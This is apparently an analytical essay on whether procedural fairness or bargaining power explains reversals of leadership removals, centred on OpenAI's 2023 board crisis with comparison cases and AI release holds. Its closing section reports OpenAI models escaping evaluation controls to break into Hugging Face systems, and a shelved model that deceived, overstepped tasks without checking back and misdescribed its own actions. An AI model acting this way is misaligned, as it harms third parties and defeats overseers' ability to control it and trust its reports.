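### How fair the process was

The process fell short on most of the six components of procedural justice, though some of the failures are clearer than others.

Before the vote, the directors heard Sutskever and Murati but gave neither Altman nor Brockman a chance to reply. When Altman asked by text to join the board's discussions early on Monday, Murati told him that the directors did not want him there. Executives argued with the board at length over the weekend, but only after it had announced its decision. Altman complained that the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back, just before they appointed Shear. These conditions favor Folger's frustration effect, in which a hearing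 raises people's hopes and makes the eventual refusal harder to accept.

The board's neutrality is more doubtful. The three independent directors had no financial stake in the result, which made them more neutral than almost anyone else at the company. But Sutskever collected the evidence, made the accusations and then voted on them, a few weeks after Altman had reduced Sutskever's role. Sutskever testified that after Toner published an article praising Anthropic in October 2023, he talked to Altman about asking her to leave the board and at one point supported the idea. Sutskever and Toner may both have voted purely on the evidence, but an employee who knew this history could reasonably have suspected a grudge.

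The directors had published no standard for how candid a chief executive must be, so nobody could tell whether they were applying one consistently. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the removal and that the directors spoke of a "pattern of behavior". A pattern can be a good reason to dismiss someone, but it is hard for outsiders to recognise because they can't see which incident went too far or why the board acted in November 2023 rather than after the ChatGPT launch a year earlier.

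Sutskever's testimony undermined confidence in the accuracy of his own memo. He said the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. He had considered the removal for a long time but spent little time checking the claims. For example, the memo alleged that Altman had left a previous job, as head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not ask Brockman about a claim that a former employer had in effect dismissed Brockman. Sutskever told the lawyers that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". His memo suggested people the directors might interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them.

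The allegations may still have been true. Murati later repeated some of them from her own experience, testifying that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The independent directors had themselves learned of important matters late. Altman denied being dishonest. A proper inquiry could have separated what witnesses had seen from what they had heard, and given the board findings it could show to staff.

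The directors removed Altman abruptly, with a few minutes' warning. They questioned his honesty and thanked him for his contributions in the same announcement. Brockman learned from a colleague that he was no longer chairman, although the board was counting on him to stay at the company. The removal also surprised many employees and the company's largest investor.

In the eyes of staff, the board's worst failure was probably its explanation for the dismissal. WilmerHale judged the statement of 17 November accurate, but the board never gave staff the detail they needed to see why a lack of candour justified immediate dismissal. The directors explained their reasons privately to Murati on Sunday night. By then she had sided with Altman, and she told him their conclusion but did not pass their reasons on to staff.

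The memo's weaknesses became known nearly two years later, so they can't have caused the revolt. The missing evidence, the lack of warning and the two changes of leader were obvious at the time, and the signatories complained about all three. They did not complain that Altman had been denied a hearing, which suggests that giving him one, without explaining more to staff, would have changed few minds.

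Sutskever had badly misjudged how staff would react. He said he had not expected them to cheer, but had not expected them to "feel strongly either way". In Barnard's terms, he had assumed that a change of chief executive fell within their zone of indifference.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

One allegation in the memo directly concerned safety. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed the safety of models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department, then under Jason Kwon, had said an upcoming model did not need to go through this board. She said that Altman was not telling the truth and that, when she checked, Kwon's account did not match Altman's. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* (2026) cites the New Yorker in identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, eleven days before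 Altman's removal.

Murati's evidence supports the claim that Altman misreported Kwon's advice, but it does not establish that GPT-4 Turbo skipped its safety review. When lawyers asked Sutskever whether the model had gone through the safety board, he said he did not know. He had not spoken to Kwon. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but later realised his knowledge was second-hand.

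Musk's lawyers went further and alleged that Altman had released the model without a review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. They put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was assuming that the allegation was true, and it was not his job to decide whether it was.

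A false report about a review would be serious for a board that oversees safety, even if the model was harmless, because directors who can't rely on such reports would have to check every review themselves. The incident would therefore have been a strong example to give staff, provided the directors had confirmed it with Kwon first. They mentioned neither the incident nor the safety board in their public statement.

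### Was it a safety intervention?

The best evidence against calling the removal a safety intervention is the WilmerHale summary, which states that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. The company had told its staff much the same within days of the removal. Murati, one of the board's two main sources, said her concerns were about management.

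Former directors describe a loss of trust in Altman that affected safety by preventing oversight. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise sharply. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Fortune (2024) reports that in the same month she and McCauley argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe AI with human-level abilities.

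These accounts are compatible. WilmerHale's wording rules out alarm about a particular product as a motive, but not a wish to restore the board's ability to supervise the company. The firm also endorsed the board's public explanation that Altman's lack of candour hindered the board "in its ability to exercise its responsibilities". Those responsibilities included the safe development of powerful AI.

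This argument could be stretched too far, because almost any quarrel between an AI company's board and its chief executive affects oversight in some way. The directors also gave their fullest explanations after the removal had failed, when they had reason to present it as a matter of principle, so evidence from the time is more useful. In her texts that weekend, Murati told Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi", meaning artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI was trying to build. She was reporting their views to the man they had dismissed, so her summary may not be fair to them, but she had no obvious reason to invent a safety motive. In its Sunday statement, the board also presented the removal as necessary to defend the mission.

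The removal was probably a safety intervention in the broad sense, because at least some of the directors acted partly to reduce risk. But it is a poor test of whether staff will accept a decision made for safety reasons, because the board never publicly identified a danger that removing Altman would reduce, and the company told its employees that safety had nothing to do with it. Some employees might have backed a dismissal based on a documented false report about a safety review, but nobody offered them that reason in November 2023.

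## Unfair process or bargaining power: other removals compared

OpenAI's staff objected to how the board had removed Altman, but they also stood to lose a great deal of money if he didn't come back, so either could explain their revolt. Removals at other organisations, where the protesters had less money at stake or less power, help to separate the two explanations.

### The case for money and leverage

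According to the rival explanation, staff and partners reverse decisions that hurt them financially, and they complain about process because it sounds more respectable. Employees would look greedy if they published a letter asking for their share sale back, and would look better blaming the process. Tech.co's *Microsoft Hires Sam Altman, OpenAI Workers Threaten to Follow* quotes the OpenAI letter's reference to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman".

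*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, sets out a detailed version of this view. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use it for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. For example, a bidder might offer a high price for the shares of a clean company, planning to raise its profits by polluting. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the result, so even one who dislikes pollution has little reason to refuse the offer. Directors who want to keep control expect this, so they start polluting before any bidder appears.

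OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against this danger by giving ordinary shareholders little power over their boards. The chapter argues that they overlooked "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who also hold large stakes in the company's future profits. Superstakeholders want profit as much as any investor does, and they can cripple the company by withdrawing skilled labour or computing power. Shares also make employees more willing to take risks, because they gain a lot if a risky strategy succeeds, whereas employees who receive only a salary mostly want a stable employer. Fear of losing their jobs does little to restrain AI developers, because other companies are eager to hire them.

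OpenAI employees were about to sell shares for cash when Altman was removed. The next day, *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the nearly complete sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, was in doubt. By Monday the buyers had still not wired the money, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the sale was back on track as soon as he returned, and put its size at up to $1 billion and possibly more. Shared equally among 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each. The money would not have been split equally, and other investors could sell too, but many employees had a lot to lose.

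The chapter reports that the sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. It describes this as an increase of nearly 300 per cent, but the correct figure is about 176 per cent, which is still a large gain for shareholders. Joshua Achiam, a long-serving OpenAI researcher, later testified in the Musk trial that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

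OpenAI's partners had leverage as well. Fortune (2023) relayed a Forbes report, based on anonymous sources, that investors were planning to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power. *Amoral Drift* cites an earlier remark by Altman that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft was also not the only company courting the staff. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes similar interest from Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce.

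### Pressure to sign and a possible bluff

In December 2023 Business Insider published interviews with current and former OpenAI employees that cast doubt on the staff letter. Some had felt pressure to sign, and one former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff, according to Wccftech. The letter's drafters were long-serving staff with the most influence and money at stake. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) adds that employees saw Microsoft as bureaucratic and feared that moving there would cost them the chance to sell shares at the new valuation.

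These interviews fit the bargaining explanation well. If staff didn't want to move, the letter was a way to get their old company back with its share price intact. But the accounts come from a handful of mostly anonymous people, so they can't show how common such motives were. The directors may also have suspected a bluff, since the Irish Times reported during the revolt that they were prepared to test employees' willingness to quit.

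The protest could also have spread for financial reasons, even if nobody felt that the process was unfair. An employee's shares would be worth little if most of the company left, so someone who preferred to stay would have more reason to leave as more colleagues signed. This resembles the threshold effect Granovetter described, with falling share values in place of social pressure.

Still, *Amoral Drift* says it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI. The share sale gave staff a financial motive, but it doesn't prove they acted on it. The board's handling of the removal also helped create that motive. Investors had reason to doubt the company's value partly because nobody had told them why Altman was gone or who would run the company beyond the next few days. If the board had settled on a successor and explained the removal convincingly, the sale might have remained viable,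 and staff would then have had less to lose.

If the problem was unfair process, boards should hold hearings and give reasons, but if it was money, they should change how they pay people. *Amoral Drift* considers giving employees more shares when the company meets safety goals and fewer when it has accidents. But whoever measures safety would then have great influence over everyone's pay. Such awards also usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers from AI may take much longer to appear.

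### Where the two explanations disagree

The explanations make different predictions when unfairness and financial loss do not occur together.

| Situation | If money and leverage decide | If legitimacy decides |
|---|---|---|
| The process seems unfair, but staff lose no money | Little protest | Strong protest |
| The process seems fair, but staff lose money and can easily leave | Staff force a reversal | Most staff accept the decision |
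| The process seems unfair, but staff have little leverage | The decision stands | Staff withhold cooperation until the decision fails |
| Protesters get their leader back without the explanation they demanded | The protest ends | They keep demanding it |

The last situation occurred at OpenAI and supports the bargaining explanation. The signatories had wanted written evidence, but no comparable staff campaign for WilmerHale's full report became public after Altman returned. A defender of the legitimacy explanation could reply that staff had also demanded new directors and trusted the ones they got.

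The second situation would be the most revealing, because it would show whether a fair process can keep people from resisting when they have both the motive and the power to do so. No well-known removal at a leading AI company fits it.

### Two removals that protesters reversed

At the University of Virginia, staff revolted even though they owned no shares. On Friday 8 June 2012, Helen Dragas, chair of the governing board, told President Teresa Sullivan that the board had enough votes to remove her. Dragas had gathered this support from members individually, without a full board meeting. Sullivan agreed to resign, and the university announced her departure on Sunday. The announcement cited little more than a philosophical difference of opinion.

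The faculty senate voted no confidence in the board, most of the deans asked for Sullivan's reinstatement, and donors threatened to stop giving. Sullivan addressed the board on 18 June, ten days after it demanded her resignation. Dragas published a detailed list of the university's problems on 21 June, but by then it persuaded few people. The next day Virginia's governor, Bob McDonnell, warned that he would ask every board member to resign unless they settled the matter by 26 June. The board voted unanimously that day to reinstate Sullivan, who stayed until 2018.

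The professors had some interests to protect, since they feared that the board wanted to cut small departments. But nobody was about to lose a million-dollar share sale, so a narrow explanation based on money fails. A broader one based on bargaining power works better, because the board gave way only after McDonnell, who had power over its members, set a deadline for them to decide, without saying which way. The protest over the process had made the dispute too damaging for him to ignore, and the board then had to choose between its original decision and the support of almost everyone it governed.

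Staff at Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England with about 25,000 employees, had weaker outside options than OpenAI staff did. On 23 June 2014 the board dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas, the chain's president. His cousin Arthur S. Demoulas led the branch of the family that owned 50.5 per cent of the shares and controlled the board. The two branches had been fighting for decades, and the board had considered removing Arthur T. the year before. His dismissal was therefore less surprising than Altman's.

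In July warehouse and office staff stopped work, although they had no union. Deliveries all but stopped, shelves emptied and customers shopped elsewhere in support. The company dismissed eight of the organisers, but the stoppage continued. On 27 August the majority shareholders agreed to sell their stake to Arthur T.'s side for more than $1.5 billion, and he returned to run the company.

Employees had some financial reasons to want him back. He had protected their bonuses and profit-sharing, and many feared that the other branch would raise prices or sell the chain. But they risked their jobs, and many part-time workers lost their hours during the dispute. Loyalty to a leader they considered fair seems to have mattered a great deal. Their leverage came from stopping a business that sells fresh food rather than from having better jobs to go to. The buyout settled the dispute, an option OpenAI's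 staff did not have because nobody can buy out a nonprofit board.

Market Basket is a rare case in which the same leader was removed twice. In May 2025 its board put Arthur T. on leave while outside lawyers investigated him, and it dismissed him in September. The shops stayed open. The investigation could support the legitimacy explanation. The bargaining explanation could also fit, since his three sisters, who together held most of the shares, now backed the board. The board had also suspended several managers it suspected of planning another stoppage. Any of these differences could explain the calmer reaction.

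### Two removals that held

Uber forced out its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, in June 2017 after months of scandal. In February a former engineer, Susan Fowler, had described sexual harassment at the company and managers' failure to deal with it. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and other lawyers at the firm Covington & Burling, who interviewed more than 200 people. The board accepted all the firm's recommendations, including one to reassign some of Kalanick's duties. Uber published the recommendations on 13 June, and Kalanick went on leave the same day.

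A week later, five large investors with about 40 per cent of the votes demanded his resignation. He argued with them for hours and then gave in. More than 1,000 employees, about 7 per cent of the workforce, signed a petition for his return, but Uber appointed a new chief executive in August.

Bargaining power explains this case as well as fair procedure does. Fair procedure could explain it because staff had seen an outside inquiry and knew what was wrong. But the inquiry didn't recommend dismissing Kalanick, and the investors' final demand was as sudden as the call that removed Altman. Uber's employees had valuable shares too, and many could reasonably have thought the shares would be worth more without him. Staff who wanted him back had no powerful ally, because the investors wanted him gone.

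Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 makes the explanations easier to tell apart. Gebru, who co-led a team studying the ethics of AI, had written a paper with colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions for staying and said she would arrange a date to leave if they weren't met. Google ended her employment immediately and said it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru said the company had fired her.

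Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 outsiders signed a letter of protest. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said Gebru had submitted the paper too late for proper review. Her colleagues objected that Google was inconsistent, because it often approved papers at equally short notice. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how her departure had led some employees to question their place at the company. Google later changed its procedures for sensitive departures, but it didn't bring Gebru back.

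Most of the signatories had no financial stake in whether Gebru stayed, so their objection is hard to explain if complaints about process are only a cover for financial interests. But only about 2 per cent of the more than 130,000 employees at Google and its parent company signed, and no competitor had offered to hire them all. The anger about the process was real, but it wasn't enough to reverse the decision.

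In a similar dispute in October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after an investigation. OpenAI said that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that the decision had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). The researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that they had followed the norms of the time and that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". OpenAI answered with both a public statement and an internal memo (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), so it evidently thought that its remaining staff needed an explanation.

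They also wrote in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition about the speed of AI development. This is some evidence against the superstakeholder argument, because employees with shares are evidently willing to support some causes that could reduce the value of those shares. But signing a petition requires much less sacrifice than giving up a share sale.

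### The five cases together

The table compares the five best-known cases. Figures for staff protest are approximate, and nobody counted the protesters at Virginia or Market Basket.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Virginia, 2012 | Market Basket, 2014 | Uber, 2017 | Google, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the person | Minutes | Two days before the announcement | None on the day, after a year of open conflict | Hours, after a week on leave | None |
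| Reasons given at the time | Lack of candour, without examples | Philosophical differences | Very few | Published findings on the company's culture | Her conditions for staying, and a late paper |
| Hearing before the decision | None | None | None known in 2014 | Hours of argument with investors | None known |
| Staff who protested | 97% | Faculty senate and most deans | Enough to halt deliveries | 7% | 2% |
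| Outside option | Microsoft jobs for all | Weak | Weak | Good individually, no joint offer | Good individually, no joint offer |
| Owners or main partner | Wanted Altman back | Governor demanded a settlement | Majority backed the removal, then sold | Large investors forced it | Company backed it |
| Result | Reversed in 5 days | Reversed 16 days after the announcement | Reversed in 65 days | Held | Held |

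In all three reversals, the board explained its decision poorly and a large part of the organisation turned against it, which fits the legitimacy explanation. But Google's explanation also failed to satisfy thousands of people, and its decision stood, so an unfair process isn't enough to reverse a decision. Protesters don't need a good outside option either, since Market Basket's staff won without one. Protesters won where so many of them acted together that the organisation could barely function, or where someone with power over the board stepped in.

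Google's decision also counts against the strongest version of the legitimacy claim, that no decision survives unless the people affected accept it. How much it counts depends on who is affected. Most Google employees may have had no objection. But many people on Gebru's own team, which the decision affected most directly, openly opposed it, and the team asked Pichai to reinstate her. The decision stood, so the claim is false if it is about people like them. Some of them later resigned, but one at a time, and by then Google had nothing to reverse.

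None of the other four organisations was trying to make AI safer. Gebru's case is almost the opposite, since Google removed someone who was warning about its technology. The cases help us understand how people react to a removal, but staff might be more forgiving of a board that could show them a serious danger.

### Ben & Jerry's and the owner who reversed its guardians

Owners, as well as staff, can undo a decision by mission guardians. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how one owner did so. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an 11-seat board with nine independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors had primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief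 executive.

The arrangement worked without open conflict for two decades. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, which expired at the end of 2022, because it no longer wanted its ice cream sold in what it called the Occupied Palestinian Territory. The independent directors had pushed for this over Unilever's objections. Unilever's chief executive at Ben & Jerry's added a sentence to the announcement promising to stay in Israel by other means, and the directors publicly disowned it.

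Several American states sold their Unilever securities under laws against boycotting Israel. The sellers included a New York pension fund with $111 million invested. The licensee sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controlled. The decision had lasted about 11 months and never took effect because the old licence had not yet expired.

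Bargaining power explains this reversal better than employees' views of the process do. Unilever owned the company and could transfer its Israeli business, while the directors could only object and go to court. But there was also a dispute about whether the decision was legitimate in Beetham's sense, meaning that people could justify it by principles they already shared. Fried and Reiter argue that the decision fell outside the company's historical mission, which covered causes such as sustainable farming and charity, and that the company's charter required the mission to be nonpartisan. The directors said the decision was part of their social mission.

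### Whether guardians defeat their own purpose

Critics of mission guardians usually predict that they will do too little because they will give in to investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much. Investors can't replace them, and it is hard to reward them for achieving a goal as vague as benefiting society. They may therefore harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". At Ben & Jerry's, the licensee's licence was about to expire, but it ended up with permanent rights. At OpenAI, Altman stayed while most of the directors left, and Sutskever and Murati left later.

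The Israeli sales are Fried and Reiter's best evidence, because the guardians wanted to end them and instead made them permanent. But the guardians did win some concessions. The directors say Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after they objected. When they sued over the Israeli deal, Unilever settled by promising $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or directly on the farmers who grow them. Fried and Reiter treat such payments as money the directors extracted from the owner, but the directors could equally see them as part of their mission. The two sides were soon back in court over whether Unilever had kept its promises.

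Fried and Reiter judge the guardians by the mission "as they saw it", which is a fair way to test whether a particular decision backfired. But it doesn't show whether the arrangement as a whole served the company's original mission. That would require comparing two decades of farming, wages and charitable giving with what Unilever would have done alone.

Fried and Reiter's account of OpenAI is weaker. Investors came close to a heavy loss, but the share sale resumed within days at the same valuation. Fried and Reiter suggest that the departures of Sutskever and Murati may have made OpenAI less safe, but nobody has measured this. Murati had worked to bring Altman back and said that her complaints about him concerned management. Fried and Reiter also concede that the directors may have had motives other than safety. If so, the outcome is weaker evidence of what happens when guardians pursue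 their mission.

They doubt that either crisis would have happened under ordinary directors answerable to people with money at risk. Market Basket is a counterexample. Its directors answered to the majority shareholders, yet they removed a leader, which lost the company most of its trade for weeks and drove those shareholders to sell. Accountable directors can also misjudge their staff. Guardians may do so more often, but two companies are too few to show that.

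Unilever's losses are also hard to attribute. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period around the announcement, but Fried and Reiter note that it published disappointing financial results at about the same time. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses. That is a reason to check the paper's interpretation against the directors' side, though it doesn't discredit the history, much of which comes from court filings and news reports.

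Later events at Ben & Jerry's show how far an owner can go. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, including years already served, which made chair Anuradha Mittal and two other directors ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

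Fried and Reiter think another crisis at OpenAI is unlikely soon, partly because its present directors know that engineers could take any project the company abandons to a competitor. If so, the main effect of the 2023 revolt may be to deter directors from making some proposals. Anthropic reduced the risk of an open conflict differently, by letting a large majority of its investors dismiss its guardians.

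### Why famous cases mislead

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong. Boards dismiss chief executives every week, usually with a short announcement and no revolt. Staff victories also make good stories. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) recounts one using internal Slack messages, and fewer people would have heard about the dispute if the president had ignored the employees.

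Looking only at famous removals can create a false link between unfair process and reversal. In an invented example, boards carry out 510 abrupt removals and 510 careful ones, and the process makes no difference to how many are reversed. Every reversal becomes famous. Careful removals that hold become famous more often than abrupt ones that hold, because outside investigations produce published reports.

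| | Abrupt removals | Careful removals |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, all famous | 10 | 10 |
| Held | 500 | 500 |
| Held and famous | 10 | 50 |
| True share reversed | 2% | 2% |
| Share reversed among famous cases | 50% | 17% |

Someone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that an abrupt process triples the risk of reversal. That estimate could be too high, but it could also be too low if abrupt removals that are never reversed attract attention because people protest, as they did at Google. We can't tell which from the famous cases alone.

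The same problem affects Fried and Reiter's argument. They exclude companies such as Hershey, whose controlling trust exists to earn money for a school, because that mission doesn't conflict with profit. Of the three companies left, Anthropic hasn't had a comparable crisis, and Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before it had one. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely.

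Cases such as Virginia and Google can still disprove a claim that something always or never happens, but no number of them can show how much a hearing or a better explanation would reduce the risk of reversal.

Testing whether unfair process or bargaining power better explains why some dismissals are reversed would require a list of removals chosen without regard to their outcome. A database that Richard Gentry and three other management researchers published in 2021 is a useful starting point. It classifies why chief executives left large American companies between 2000 and 2018, but it was not designed to record whether staff or partners got a dismissal reversed, and no systematic count of such reversals appears to exist. Researchers would have to add that information and judge each board's process from documents written before the outcome was known.

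If 2 per cent of careful removals and 4 per cent of abrupt ones failed, a study would also need about 1,140 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The leading AI companies have removed only a handful of chief executives.

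## Release holds, model withdrawals and advisory councils at AI companies

AI companies rarely remove a chief executive, but they often delay models, withdraw products, restrict customers and appoint advisers. In some cases, the same company made a similar decision twice, with a different procedure or result.

| Decision | Was safety the reason? | Who objected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google appoints an outside AI ethics council, March 2019 | Partly | More than 2,500 employees, and outsiders | Dissolved after nine days |
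| OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT, August 2025 | Not the stated reason | Subscribers | Reversed for paying users within days |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Not the stated reason | A smaller group of users | Held |
| Anthropic refuses two military uses of its models, February 2026 | Largely | The US defence department | Held past the customer's deadline |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra, August 2026 | Yes | None known | Ended with a release in September |
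| OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | None known | Held, with a successor in November |

Executives took all six decisions, so none of them tests whether a board or committee can overrule a company's leaders.

### Google's advisory council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They could not stop a product, so the council was at most a weak safety measure.

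One member of Google's advisory council was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. More than 2,500 employees signed a petition for her removal, objecting to her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On 4 April Google dissolved the whole council, saying it couldn't work as intended "in the current environment".

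The signatories were about 2.5 per cent of the workforce of Google and its parent company. A similar share, 2 per cent, protested over Timnit Gebru's departure 20 months later, but only the first protest succeeded. The most likely reason is that Google lost so little by backing down in 2019. The council had never met and no product depended on it, whereas bringing Gebru back would have meant overruling the head of AI research.

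The petitioners cared mainly about who would give the advice. If Google had explained more fully how it chose the members, that would probably not have satisfied people who thought James's views disqualified her, which fits Skitka's research on moral mandates. Consulting staff beforehand could still have helped, because Google would have learned of the objection while it could change the list without embarrassment.

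### Two attempts to withdraw GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, without warning on 7 August 2025, the day it introduced GPT-5. The company said the change would simplify ChatGPT, because GPT-5 would decide how much effort each question needed and users would no longer have to choose a model. Many subscribers complained that they had lost a tool they relied on or a companion whose warmth they valued. The next day Altman said paying subscribers could have the model back, and OpenAI restored it within days. He also promised plenty of notice before any later withdrawal.

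There were safety reasons to withdraw GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI had reversed an update that made the model flatter users too readily, and critics worried that some people were becoming dependent on it. But OpenAI did not cite safety when it withdrew the model in August, so the protest shows how customers react to losing a product. They might have reacted differently to a safety warning.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its conversational style. It also said that it had since improved newer models in response, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Some of those users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal.

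The second attempt came with notice and a detailed explanation, which the first lacked. It also faced far fewer opponents, and so fewer people who could threaten to cancel a subscription. These two differences are connected, because most users had moved to other models in the six months between the attempts. Notice may therefore have helped more by reducing the loss than by making the process look fair.

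### Anthropic's limits on military use

A company's staff may welcome a safety limit that a major customer rejects. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US defence department, but refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and set a deadline of 27 February. It threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could also cost the company business with military contractors.

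Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, a safety reason, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, a more political one. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department then applied the label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. Anthropic sued in March.

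Anthropic employees publicly defended the refusal, and hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to keep the same limits. These people chose to speak out, so their statements don't show what the rest of the staff thought. The customer rejected Anthropic's position entirely despite this visible support.

The department objected that a supplier had no right to decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. A hearing or a better explanation would not have helped, because the department had negotiated with Anthropic for weeks and knew its reasons. Someone who denies that a company is entitled to make a decision can still reject the result after a courteous process and a clear explanation.

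Anthropic maintained its refusal after the deadline, even though the customer carried out its threat. This is further evidence that an intervention can survive without acceptance by everyone it affects. Anthropic's bargaining power may explain the outcome just as well. The contract was small compared with the company's revenue of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic also recruits people by promising caution, so it might have lost staff it could not easily replace if it had given way.

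### The two OpenAI holds of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then had to decide how fast to continue with Astra, a more capable model that was not involved in the break-in.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the top level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes a model at this level as able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

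OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for the newest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, as were many smaller jobs that did not yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, so other researchers waited longer.

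On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model to do so. It released the model that month with stronger safeguards. A temporary hold like this one has failed if it ended because opponents got their way, but not if it ended because the company met the conditions. Outsiders have trouble telling which happened when the company judges its own safeguards.

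The second hold concerned GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version planned for October. OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, publicly attributed the decision to the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond the task without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). In tests the model also sometimes failed to describe accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

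Neither hold led to a known staff protest, but a belief that the process was fair is only one possible reason. CNA reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that researchers inside the company had raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, so some of the people affected presumably wanted the hold. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and the wait was short enough that few people would risk their jobs over it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the safety tests of the next version, on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned October release.

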